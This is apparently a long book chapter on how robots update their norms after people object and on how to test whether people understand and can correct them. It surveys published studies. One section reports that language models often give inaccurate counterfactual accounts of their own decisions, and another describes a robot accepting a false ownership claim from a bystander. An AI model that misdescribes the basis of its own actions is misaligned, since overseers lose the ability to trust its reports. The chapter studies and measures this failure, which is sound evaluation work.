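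A rule based on surprise is hardest to apply when a robot does nothing. Wang and colleagues' method checks each new action in a plan, but Ackerman was surprised because the robot on the ramp stayed still. The robot's planner would have to treat waiting as an action and compare it with what a person approaching in a wheelchair would expect.

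## Changing the plan when people object

Even a good explanation would have left the Starship robot standing on the kerb ramp. Ackerman needed it to treat her objection as a reason to do something else. People object to robots in many ways, and the less they put into words, the more the robot has to guess:

| Reaction | Example | What it could change | What the robot has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
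| A rule | "You must not leave the store" | The list of norms | How the rule ranks against the others |
| A permission | "You may leave the store" | The list of norms | Which norm it cancels |
| A hypothetical | "Suppose you didn't have to bring everything" | Nothing, until the person adopts it | Very little |
| A correction after the fact | "You shouldn't have thrown that away" | Norms, and beliefs about the object | Which other objects it covers |
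| A push | A nurse holds the robot back | The movement, and perhaps the goals behind it | What was wrong with the movement |
| A frown or a step back | A shopper backs away from Marty | The robot's distance or speed | Whether the robot was the cause |

### Adding, removing and supposing norms

Kasenberg and colleagues built a dialogue system for the shop robot that lets its owner change the robot's norms in ordinary English, using certain phrases. "You must", "you should" and "you have to" add a requirement, while "you mustn't", "you shouldn't" and "you can't" add a prohibition. "You don't have to" removes a requirement, and "you may" removes a prohibition. After each change, the robot says "Okay" and recalculates which norms its past behaviour broke.

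In one example, the robot has already come home with only the glasses when the owner says, "You must not leave the store." If the owner then asks which rules it broke, the robot mentions the missing watch and adds that it left the store. The system can handle a correction after the fact, but the result is odd because the robot reports breaking a rule that nobody had given it at the time. Someone reviewing the events later could easily conclude that it had disobeyed. If the system recorded when it received each rule, the robot could say, "I left before you told me not to."

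The phrases can also confuse people. The system interprets "you can not" as "you're free not to", which removes a requirement, whereas "you can't" adds a prohibition. If an owner said "You can not leave the store" to keep the robot inside, the system would at most remove a requirement to leave.

To remove a norm, the owner has to specify it exactly. "You may leave the store" cancels "You must not leave the store", but "You may go home now" presumably wouldn't. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a later version could accept approximate matches and ask when it isn't sure which norm the owner means. That would be more convenient, but strict matching keeps an owner who says "You may take the watch" from accidentally cancelling the norm against theft.

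A hypothetical lets the owner see the effect of a change before making it. In the example, the owner says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." The robot plans again without the errand and replies that it would have left the store and broken no rules. If the owner then says "Make it so", the robot adopts the change, though the shopping trip itself stays as it was. The owner still has to listen carefully, because the robot doesn't mention that it would have come home with nothing.

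A builder who uses a language model as the planner can change its norms by rewriting the prompt. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tested this by reversing the house rules in 11 episodes. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original rules, it also passed under the reversed ones, so the models were following the written rules and not just general assumptions about households. This looks much better than the results in NormAct, where planners often broke a norm that the prompt stated exactly, but *LUDIUS* counted only cases that a model had already passed. Its rules also stay the same all week, so the test doesn't show how well a model changes its plan when someone objects halfway through a task.

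### What "Okay" leaves out

The main weakness of the dialogue system is that a new norm automatically outranks the older ones. Suppose the owner says "You must not leave the store" before the robot's next trip. The robot again has money for one item, and these are its main options:

| What the robot does | Thefts | Items missing | Breaks the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the shop | 0 | 2 | 0 |
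| Buys one item and leaves | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Buys one item, steals the other and leaves | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The norm against theft rules out the last option as long as it outranks the errand. The choice between the other two depends on where the new rule goes:

| Rank of the new rule | Comparison that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Staying breaks it 0 times, leaving breaks it once | The robot stays in the shop for good |
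| Equal to the errand, with a weight of 1 each | 2 + 0 for staying, 1 + 1 for leaving | A tie, so it may do either |
| Lowest | Staying misses 2 items, leaving misses 1 | It comes home with one item |

The system would choose the first of these and say "Okay", just as it would for the other two. The owner would find out only when the robot didn't come home.

Ranking new rules highest could even make the robot steal. Suppose it starts with only the norm against theft, and the owner then adds the errand: "You must leave the store while holding everything." The errand is newer, so it outranks the norm, and the robot buys one item and steals the other, although it has the same two rules as in the original example.

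The robot should state these consequences before it agrees. It can already do this, because "suppose" makes it work out what it would do under changed norms. Kasenberg and colleagues propose that it could plan with the new norm at several priorities and ask the owner which result is best. It might say, "If that comes first, I'll stay in the shop and you'll get nothing. If the shopping comes first, I'll bring you one item and break your rule." Many owners would probably reply that they meant neither, and only wanted the robot to wait until they arrived. The robot needn't ask when every ranking leads to the same plan. This would spare people a lot of questions, but the robot would still have to do the extra planning.

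*Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* (Van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser, 2015) recommends a more general version of this check for software that supports people in daily life. Before such a system adopts a norm, it should determine whether it can comply and tell people how far it can guarantee compliance. If it cannot satisfy the norm, it can ask the person who created it for a solution.

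### What a robot can learn from "that's mine"

People seldom state a rule when they object. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The objection conveys that the mug belongs to Casey, that the robot shouldn't pick it up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. Their system stores these separately, as a claim about who owns an object, a permission or prohibition for that object, and a general norm such as "don't throw away anything that someone owns".

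This system treats ownership as a probability. If the robot is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and Alexis is the only person it is tracking, it is 75 per cent sure that the norm forbids throwing the wallet away. It then obeys or ignores the norm depending on a threshold the user sets. Two people can own the same thing, so the probabilities for one object may add up to more than 100 per cent.

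The robot can also work backwards from a prohibition to an owner, using Bayes' rule:

`P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)`

For example, suppose the robot has a norm against throwing away things that people own. There is a 0.3 probability that a drinks can belongs to Casey, and otherwise it has no owner. Someone then tells the robot not to throw the can away. If the ownership norm is the robot's only norm about throwing things away, P(forbidden) was also 0.3, and the probability that the can is Casey's rises to 1. But if the robot also has a norm against throwing away red things, and the can is red, P(forbidden) was already 1. The prohibition then gives no evidence about the owner, so the probability stays at 0.3.

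An unexpected prohibition might also mean that the robot's norms are wrong. Under Tan and colleagues' rule of thumb, the robot learns a new norm if its existing norms conflict with more than 10 per cent of the permissions people have given it. Otherwise, it keeps its norms and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

They tested the system on 20 simulated coloured blocks, of which three people owned five each. The robot had to learn not to throw away anyone's blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. This is how often the norms it learned gave the right answer about what it could do:

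| What the robot knew about owners | Told about all blocks | Told about half | Told about a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain who owned what | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Only 40 to 80 per cent sure | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed it was allowed to do anything would have been right 58.3 per cent of the time. The norms behind the weaker scores matter more than the scores, because when the robot had little or uncertain information, it often learned norms that fit the examples but differed considerably from the real ones. Such a robot might leave the right block alone and, if asked why, truthfully give a reason that nobody there would recognise. People can correct this by telling it the actual norm.

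In another test, the robot learned while it worked. Each time it wrongly acted or held back, the simulated instructor told it what it could do with that object and, if a norm depended on ownership, who owned it. The robot made an average of 6.3 mistakes over 20 objects, both when collecting them and when throwing them away. Without learning, it would have averaged 8.75 mistakes when collecting and 15 when throwing away. The robot learned quickly from no prior knowledge, but a household would have to watch it closely on its first day.

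Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on Baxter, a research robot. When Baxter tried to throw away a red object, Xuan said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left the other red objects alone because it correctly predicted that they were hers too. Later Jake asked it to throw away an object it predicted was Xuan's, and it refused and apologised. But when Jake claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot accepted his claim and threw it away.

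### When people only react

A push is easy to notice but gives little information about what was wrong. Dragan also co-wrote *Physical interaction as communication*, a paper on learning a robot's objectives from people's corrections as it moves. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (2026) cites it. A robot can also learn a person's objectives by keeping a probability for each thing they might want and updating it after every choice they make. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) takes this approach with a robot's human teammate.

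The same method could apply to pushes. Suppose a hospital robot assigns equal probability to the staff on a ward caring most about quiet and caring most about speed, and a nurse then pushes it back. If staff who wanted quiet would do this 60 per cent of the time and staff who wanted speed 20 per cent of the time, the probability of quiet rises to 0.75. A second push raises it to 0.9. But the nurse may have been keeping the robot away from a drip stand. The robot's model doesn't include that explanation, so each push would raise the probability it assigns to quiet even if the staff cared most about speed.

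Faces and posture are even harder to interpret. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that uses facial expressions, speech and posture to detect when a robot has made a mistake or confused someone, but a frown doesn't show what the robot should have done. Some researchers nevertheless want robots to learn whole tasks from such signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) cites the EMPATHIC framework as an example of learning tasks from implicit human feedback.

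Other researchers read the reaction from the brain. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), software converts people's neural responses into a reward for a simulated robot arm, which learns to move objects around obstacles. The arm learned significantly better than one given rare feedback (a sparse reward) and about as well as one given frequent feedback (a dense reward). This could suit someone who already uses a brain-computer interface, but pedestrians won't wear one to help a delivery robot.

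A robot that relies on reactions will also detect some people's objections more easily than others'. Ackerman could only have backed away into traffic, and Girma couldn't have objected to the robot in her way with a look. The robot could mistake ordinary movement for an objection, too, since a shopper who steps away from Marty may just have remembered something they need to buy.

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that systems monitor emotional reactions as one sign that norms no longer suit people's values. It warns that a single departure from a norm may be noise, while repeated departures and open challenges are real evidence. This is a research agenda, not a system they have built, but the advice seems right for a supermarket. One frown should at most make Marty slow down. If hundreds of shoppers back away from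 the robot in the same narrow aisle, Stop & Shop should change Marty's route.

### Learning in both directions

When a robot learns from a person's corrections, the person is usually also learning what the robot has understood. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot share a reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. Yuan and colleagues studied a version in which the human also tries to work out what the robot currently believes and chooses corrections to suit. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), they found evidence that the human and the robot learned from each other.

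This is another reason for a robot to be open about its goals. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue that people who can see the gaps in a robot's understanding will teach it more efficiently, although they only propose an experiment to test different ways of showing those gaps. The hospital robot could say, "I'm slowing down because I think you want quiet," and the nurse could then tell it about the drip stand.

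Adapting to each person isn't always worth the effort. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports that, in simulations, whether the robot shared the person's values mattered for trust when the task was risky. In its user study, adapting during the task improved trust and perceived performance when the robot had no good initial estimate of the person's values. A robot that starts with a good estimate may gain little from adapting. These studies concern one person's priorities within a shared task, not a community's norms. A delivery robot that adapted fully to an impatient customer might learn not to give way to other people.

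### The sign on the door

Sometimes the person who objects isn't there. A "Do Not Disturb" sign is an objection that somebody made in advance, and a robot has to notice it before it knocks. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between what an instruction takes for granted and what the robot can verify. Their framework works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, lists the assumptions behind the instruction and the evidence that would test them. "Enter the room and talk to them" assumes that the people inside will accept a visitor.
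2. The robot gathers the evidence, for example from its camera, a smart lock or a calendar.
3. The language model revises its list and keeps only the mismatches that the evidence supports.
4. The robot chooses a repair. It puts safety first, then norms, then coordination between people, and finally efficiency.

The repair depends on the type of mismatch. If an object isn't suitable for the task, the robot checks it again and adapts the plan. If an earlier step is missing, the robot adds it. If the instruction is based on faulty reasoning, such as using water on an electrical fire, the robot asks about the goal or offers a safer alternative. If the plan would break a norm, the robot asks for permission. If two people want different things, it proposes a compromise or refers the matter to someone with authority.

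Zhang and colleagues tested the system on ten everyday scenes, five times each, and it responded as intended in 44 of the 50 trials. It got the "Do Not Disturb" scene right all five times, either asking for permission or staying out. Three people with backgrounds in robotics also labelled the trials without seeing the system's answers. The system chose the same mismatch type as they did in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for a language model that gathered no evidence.

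Evidence matters a great deal, but one test exaggerates how much. In a separate test that used only text prompts, the system identified the "Do Not Disturb" problem in all ten trials when it had information from the door sign, lock and calendar, and in none when the researchers removed all three. No system could have done better without them, because nothing else suggested that the people inside wanted privacy. Ten scenes that the researchers designed themselves are also a small sample of what a robot will meet in a hotel corridor.

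### Who may change a norm?

The shop robot accepts norms from whoever is speaking, and Baxter accepted Jake's word about Xuan's property. Kasenberg and colleagues recognise that this is dangerous and suggest that only trusted users should be able to remove norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues would similarly restrict changes to people in the owner's social circle who have the appropriate rights. In contrast, *How to gain control and influence algorithms* (Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) argues that everyone a system affects should be able to contest its design, and that contesting it has to lead to actual change.

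These positions are compatible if a robot separates the right to object from the right to rewrite its norms. Kuilman and colleagues leave the decision about what to change to the system's designers, because software that decided this automatically might overlook the very thing that people were objecting to. One possible division for a public robot would be:

| Person | Can do immediately | Needs someone else's agreement |
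|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Make the robot give way or leave their belongings alone | Any change that outlasts the encounter |
| User | Add norms for their own errand | Removing a norm that protects other people |
| Operator | Change most norms and their ranking | Removing a fixed norm |

With this arrangement, Ackerman could have moved the robot without an account or a password, and a prankster couldn't have taught it to block ramps. The prankster could still delay the robot by asking it to give way every few minutes, but that seems acceptable.

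Kasenberg and colleagues also suggest making some moral norms impossible to remove. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues would let a system learn norms that make it more convenient to use, but suspect that people should specify safety norms explicitly. In their example, it may be right for a system to release its owner's medical data after an accident to a helper who has no medical certificate, so a permanent norm shouldn't always take priority. A builder can allow for this by making the privacy norm permanent but ranking it below a norm about saving life. Nobody could then delete the privacy norm to satisfy their curiosity, but the system could still release the data in an emergency.

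People can abuse the right to change a system's norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues discuss software that alerts a parent when a child leaves a certain area, and consider it unethical for a school to use such software to catch children skipping classes. A school might well count as part of the child's social circle, so the system would have to check the purpose of a norm as well as who is requesting it.

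### When two people disagree

Zhang and colleagues' system did worst when people wanted opposite things. In one scenario, a parent told it to turn the television off and a child told it not to. In another, a doctor said "Continue treatment" and the patient said "Stop now." The system responded as intended in three of five trials of each scenario. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying who has a stake and whose role takes priority.

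The proposed answer is to negotiate or refer the matter to someone with authority, but the robot has to do something in the meantime. Leaving the television on during the discussion lets the child have their way. Continuing a treatment is much worse, because the patient is undergoing something they have refused. A builder should therefore decide in advance what the robot does while people argue, and a patient who can refuse treatment should be able to stop it immediately.

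*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) shows how to write a norm that depends on the patient's consent. A simulated care robot must give care from the moment the patient consents until the patient withdraws consent, and must then give none until the patient consents again. The patient can therefore change what the norm requires at any time by speaking, without anyone editing the robot's list of norms.

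They compared this with a robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning, which did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps in each of 500 trials. As with the robot in the hospital corridor, its representation of the current state left out the relevant part of the past, here the patient's last answer.

Not every conflict has such a clear answer. In the example of the child's location, one parent wants an alert if the child leaves the area, and the other comes home early and takes the child shopping. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues would let the system consider that the alert exists to keep the child safe, and that the child is with someone the family trusts. Withholding the alert would spare the first parent some worry, but it would be a bad idea if the parents were separated and disagreed about who could take the child, which the system might not know.

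### How far should one correction reach?

If someone stops a robot from throwing away Casey's red can, the robot could conclude that it should spare that can, all of Casey's cans, all red objects or everything in the room. Tan and colleagues' method looks for a rule that covers the forbidden object without covering objects that people have allowed. After a single objection, before people have allowed any objects, all four rules fit equally well. The robot has to choose between them mainly by using the reason it was given, such as "that's Casey's", so if it hears only "Don't!" it should ask why.

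Tan and colleagues assume that a rule someone states directly may be broader than the speaker intends, but is unlikely to be narrower. "Don't touch my stuff!" often means "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but the speaker hardly ever means everybody's stuff. The robot therefore adds exceptions to a stated rule if they fit earlier examples, and doesn't extend the rule to other people's things.

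The harm a mistake would do should matter too. A robot that extends a prohibition too far leaves some rubbish on the table, but one that extends a permission too far may throw away a photograph that someone can't replace. So it makes sense to generalise prohibitions fairly freely and permissions hardly at all.

In Pittsburgh, the correction seems to have been too narrow. Starship changed its map at one intersection, which doesn't help a wheelchair user at the next one. Kuilman and colleagues write that when someone contests a system, designers can change the information it works from, the goal it pursues, or what it can detect. The new map corrected the information. A norm about keeping every ramp clear would have changed the goal, and teaching the robot to recognise a waiting wheelchair would have changed what it can detect.

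Norms also shouldn't change too often. Ajmeri and colleagues point out that people can't coordinate around norms that change too quickly, although norms that change too slowly become irrelevant or lose people's trust. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues cite experience with office assistant software, whose users could find it disconcerting when it behaved differently from day to day, even if it was improving. If hospital staff have learned where the robot waits, it should tell them before it starts waiting somewhere else.

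### Undoing a misread reaction

A robot that learns from reactions will misread some of them and may not find out. In Tan and colleagues' task, if nobody corrects the robot, it treats the silence as approval and records its own prediction as a correct example. That works in a simulation where the instructor corrects every mistake, but in a kitchen the silence may just mean that Casey is out.

Their system keeps what people have told it, and what it has predicted from an object's appearance, separate from what it has inferred from its norms. This is a useful safeguard against treating its own conclusions as new evidence. A builder could extend it by storing each objection with the changes it caused. Someone who discovered a misunderstanding could then delete the objection and have the robot work out its norms again without it.

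An even simpler option is to limit what an ambiguous reaction can do. A push or a frown could make the robot stop, move back or ask a question, but the effect could expire when the encounter ends. Only words, or a pattern of reactions that a person has reviewed, would change a stored norm. The robot would learn more slowly, but the nurse who moved it away from a drip stand wouldn't find out weeks later that doing so had made deliveries late.

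When the robot admits a misunderstanding, it should be careful about what it promises. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises restored less and less trust as a robot's failures accumulated, and in which a broken promise damaged trust more than a failure after a simpler repair. It is safer for the robot to say "I've gone back to my normal speed", which the staff can check, than "It won't happen again".

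## Testing whether people understand and can correct the robot

Hospital staff can see for themselves how fast a robot is moving, but claims about its openness are harder to check. A company could ask people whether they found its robot easy to understand, whether they liked it and whether they trusted it. Their answers wouldn't show that they knew where the robot was about to go, that its explanations were true, or that it changed when somebody objected. An evaluator needs a separate test for each:

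| Question | Test | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Do people understand the robot? | They predict its next act or name its goal in a new situation | They say it was easy to understand |
| Is its account faithful? | The evaluator creates the situation it described and watches what it does | People find the explanation convincing |
| Do corrections take effect? | The evaluator compares its behaviour before and after a correction | The robot says "Okay" |
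| Is people's trust justified? | The evaluator compares how far they rely on it when it is right and when it is wrong | They give it a high rating for trust |

A robot can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A robot that always follows the same line on the floor is easy to predict, even if it invents every explanation. The shop robot's explanations are faithful, but its owner could still misunderstand them.

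The evaluator then has to decide who takes part, where to run the tests, what to measure and what counts as a pass. The hospital delivery robot with a rule against blocking doorways can illustrate these decisions.

### Who takes part

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned evaluation of a robot that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. The first step is to list patients, visitors and medical staff separately, with each group's abilities, vulnerabilities and expectations. A delivery robot also meets porters, cleaners and people who are blind, deaf or in wheelchairs. Each group needs its own result, because an average can hide a complete failure in one group. If 81 of 90 nurses understand a signal and none of 10 visitors do, the overall score is still 81 per cent.

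Researchers often test whoever is easiest to recruit. The museum visitors who watched Schreiter and colleagues' robot had a keen interest in technology, and everyone in the survey about the surprising kitchen robot came from an academic institution. The evaluator should test the hospital robot with both people who have never seen it and people who work beside it every day. Since real bystanders don't get a briefing, the people playing bystanders shouldn't get one either.

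### Video, laboratory or corridor

| Setting | Good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Online video | Comparing many designs with hundreds of people | The robot's size and noise, awkward viewing angles, any risk from a wrong guess |
| Laboratory | Measuring mistakes with a real robot under controlled conditions | Strangers, other errands, weeks of use |
| Field | Seeing what people do when nobody has prepared them | Control over events, and often any chance to ask people what they understood |

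Signals that work on video can fail in person. People understood Schreiter and colleagues' messages far better online than in the museum. The setting had a much weaker effect on people's ratings of how easy the messages were to understand, so a study that collected only those ratings would have missed most of the drop in understanding.

Other comparisons found smaller differences. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) describes a system that gave people spoken instructions for a task with wires and a lamp. People rated its helpfulness and their own understanding about the same online and in person, but their rating for trust and competence was 5.74 online and 4.87 in person. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) cites recent experiments that found no significant difference between meeting a social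 robot in person and through a medium such as video.

Those robots mainly talked, and speech probably loses less on video than a light or a movement does. Online studies therefore seem good enough for choosing between two wordings of an explanation. Anything that depends on distance, angle, noise or how people move around the robot needs a real one. On that last point, *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people give physical robots more personal space than characters on a screen, and can be more willing to do what the robots ask.

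Field studies are the best way to learn about bystanders. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video analysis of robots in transit spaces, reviews research in which bystanders dodged robots, played with their sensors and, in Tallinn, helped delivery robots stuck in the snow. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026), a field study of robotic benches, describes earlier research in which people on the street stepped aside, changed pace or briefly gave up their priority to let robots pass.

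If people keep making way for a robot, its log will look good because the robot arrives on time and touches nobody. Starship relied on a similar measure when it said in its second statement about Ackerman that she had got past "without stopping". An evaluator should instead count how often people stop, step aside or leave the pavement, and how often the robot gives way to them. The evaluator can collect these counts by following the robot on foot, and *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) offers a step-by-step guide to walking along with robots in city streets. Watching doesn't show what people were thinking, so the evaluator should also ask some of them afterwards where they had expected the robot to go.

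### What a short visit misses

Most studies in this field involve one brief encounter, but people's view of a robot keeps changing. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that first impressions depend heavily on appearance and that the effects of novelty fade over weeks. Visitors may watch a robot closely because it is new, and so understand it better than they would after a month of walking past it.

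Familiarity can also make people careless. A nurse who has seen the robot stop for her two hundred times may no longer look before she steps out. Pagliarani and colleagues consider overtrust after many routine encounters the most important case, and a single session can't reveal it. A robot that learns may also change after people have formed an idea of how it behaves.

Repeated errors affect trust differently from a single error. Pagliarani and colleagues cite evidence that trust depends on the size and sequence of errors, particularly those near the end of an encounter, and that people regain lost trust slowly. A laboratory study with one staged mistake followed by a questionnaire can't show whether staff will stop using the robot after its fifth wrong delivery.

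Stress is the hardest of these to reproduce. Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot got people to take a wrong turn during an evacuation scenario. Participants who can explain a robot's lights when calm may not be able to when an alarm is ringing. An evaluator can add some pressure by giving people a deadline or a full tray to carry, but can't safely create a real emergency.

Some of these gaps are easy to reduce. The evaluator could test hospital staff on the robot's first day, after two weeks and after three months, and again after any large software update. Visitors need a different plan because many will see the robot only once.

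### Can people predict what it will do?

To test understanding, the evaluator shows people a new situation and asks what the robot will do, because a situation they have already watched would only test their memory.

Narayan (2025) used this method in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, with 39 people and two simulated robots. One robot was a taxi that had to deliver a package on a small grid. It lost points for driving through mud and gained points for passing through a recharging station. Participants watched examples and then predicted the taxi's path on new grids. The mud appeared as yellow squares and the recharging stations as green hexagons, so people couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud.

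Narayan scored whether each predicted path was one the robot would consider best. She also measured "regret", how many points worse the predicted path was than the best one. Regret separates near misses from serious misunderstandings. For the hospital robot, expecting it to stop a metre from where it stops is a near miss, but expecting it to give way when it won't could get someone hurt.

The thesis tested whether people learn more if they have to explain their predictions or correct mistaken examples. The groups didn't differ by a statistically significant amount, either in their predictions or in their ratings of whether each step had improved their understanding. In pilot sessions, people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. This is a good reason not to rely on such ratings, because people may learn more from a test that proves them wrong.

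The questions need to vary in difficulty. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) used six new situations, two each of low, medium and high difficulty. The questions should also cover both the robot's next action and its goal. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) asked about these separately and had people rate their certainty in each answer from 1 to 7. A visitor in the corridor mainly needs to know the robot's next action, while a nurse waiting for supplies needs to know its goal. The certainty ratings identify people who are confidently wrong, who are probably the most likely to step into the robot's path.

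Many people will guess correctly without an explanation, so the evaluator needs a baseline. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test for explanations from language models. The predictor guesses the model's answer before seeing an explanation, then guesses again after seeing it. If people are right 60 per cent of the time before the explanation and 75 per cent after, the explanation may have added 15 points. With human participants, some of that gain could come from thinking about the question twice. A comparison group that guesses twice without an explanation would show how much.

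People also have to predict what the robot will do, which may differ from what they think it should do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tells participants this. The instruction is especially important when a test involves norms, because a nurse who thinks robots should give way to trolleys may predict that this one will. The evaluator should therefore include situations where the robot's rules and common sense lead to different actions.

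### How surprising was the whole route?

A prediction test usually asks about one moment. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a measure for a whole trajectory:

`predictability = (1/N) × log P(trajectory | goal, situation)`

N is the number of steps, and P is the probability that people would have assigned to the robot's trajectory if they had known its goal. The closer the result is to zero, the more predictable the robot was. Dragan and colleagues assumed in their earlier formula that people expect the most efficient path, but here P can come from people's actual expectations.

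If P is the product of a probability for each step, its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms for the steps. Suppose the hospital robot makes four turns on each of two routes:

| Route | Probability people gave to each turn | Ordinary average | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surprise | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.675 | −0.68 |
| Steady | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | −0.51 |

The route with the surprise scores better than the steady one on the ordinary average, but worse with the logarithm, which penalises very unlikely steps heavily. That penalty is sensible for a robot in a corridor, where one unexpected turn can cause a collision.

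But averaging over a long route can still hide a surprising step. If people give 39 steps a probability of 0.9 and one lunge a probability of 0.01, the score is −0.22, which is better than either route in the table. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend also reporting rare and extreme behaviour, since a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials. The simplest way to do this would be to report the least expected step alongside the average.

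To estimate P, they suggest asking people to demonstrate or approve the motion they would choose for the robot, fitting a statistical model to the results, and refining the estimate by recording when people intervene. Suppose 60 per cent of demonstrations pass close to a bed and 40 per cent swing wide. In trials, people let the robot continue 30 per cent of the time when it passes close and 90 per cent when it swings wide. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the close route and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the wide one. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives probabilities of one third and two thirds.

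The refinement has a weakness, because people also intervene when a robot does what they expect. A nurse may stop it because she correctly predicts that it will pass too close to the bed. The refined score therefore mixes what people expect with what they approve of. Pagliarani and colleagues call both estimates proxies and say that researchers should check them against how accurately people predict what the robot will do, using new participants and conditions.

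### Does the robot do what it said it would have done?

A robot's explanation of its actions also implies what it would do in other circumstances. The evaluator can ask the robot what would have made it act differently, create that situation, and compare its behavior with its answer.

Suppose the hospital robot has waited three minutes in an alcove, because it will block a doorway only if it expects to save more than five minutes. A nurse asks what would have changed its decision:

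| The robot's answer | What happens when the evaluator tries it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "A wait of two hours" | It blocks the doorway | True, but of little use |
| "A wait of four minutes" | It stays in the alcove | False |
| "A wait of six minutes" | It blocks the doorway | True and useful |

Language models often fail this test in one of the two ways shown in the table. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. Each model then had to change the person's details to flip its own prediction. The researchers had already collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of details, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

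In the income task, the models' changes flipped the prediction 97 per cent of the time on average, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the success rate fell to 36 per cent, mostly because the models changed too little. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest change that worked in about 3 per cent of cases when they weren't asked for it and 15 per cent when they were. These models dated from 2025 or earlier and none was controlling a robot, so the figures may not hold for a robot planner of late 2026. The procedure works well for robots too, but an evaluator should ask for the smallest change, because otherwise a robot can pass by describing extreme situations.

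Before testing the robot in the new situation, the evaluator should also clear the conversation from its memory, or use an identical robot that wasn't part of the conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that leaving the original prediction and the request for an explanation in a model's context has a large effect on its next answer. If the robot's behaviour varies from run to run, the evaluator should run several trials of each situation.

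The same test works for norms. If a robot says it took a detour to keep a ramp clear, the evaluator can run the trip again with the ramp fenced off so that nobody can use it. If the robot still takes the detour, the ramp probably wasn't the reason, unless the robot didn't detect the fence. Some claims, such as "I would have braked harder if a child had been there," are too dangerous to test directly, so the evaluator can use a dummy or a simulation.

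A robot that passes has given a reliable account of its behaviour, but not necessarily of how it makes decisions. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a neural network decides whom in a group a robot should speak to and what kind of remark to make. Simple decision trees learn to imitate the network's choices, and GPT-5.4 turns the relevant branches into an explanation. Because the trees may imitate the network imperfectly and GPT-5.4 may misdescribe the trees, an evaluator has to compare the final explanation with what the network does. If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, an evaluator can also edit that text and check whether the action changes accordingly.

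### Did the correction take effect?

Suppose a nurse tells the hospital robot not to wait in front of the lifts. The evaluator has prepared 20 situations in which the robot has to wait somewhere. Before the correction, it waited in front of the lifts in 8 of them and in acceptable places in the other 12. The evaluator runs all 20 again afterwards:

| | Behaviour changed | Behaviour stayed the same | Total |
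|---|---|---|---|
| Should change | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Should stay the same | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The robot made 6 of the 8 changes it needed to make (75 per cent). It also changed its behaviour in 4 of the 12 situations where no change was needed (33 per cent). Perhaps it took "in front of the lifts" to mean the whole lobby and stopped using an alcove where it was in nobody's way.

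The robot did the right thing in 14 of the 20 situations, or 70 per cent. That is only 10 percentage points better than a robot that ignored the nurse completely, which would have scored 60 per cent because 12 situations needed no change. The evaluator should report both percentages.

The percentages are also imprecise. With only 8 situations that should change, a score of 6 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 41 to 93 per cent. More situations would narrow this range. If the robot runs on a trained model, some of its behaviour may change by chance, so the evaluator should also repeat the 20 situations without any correction.

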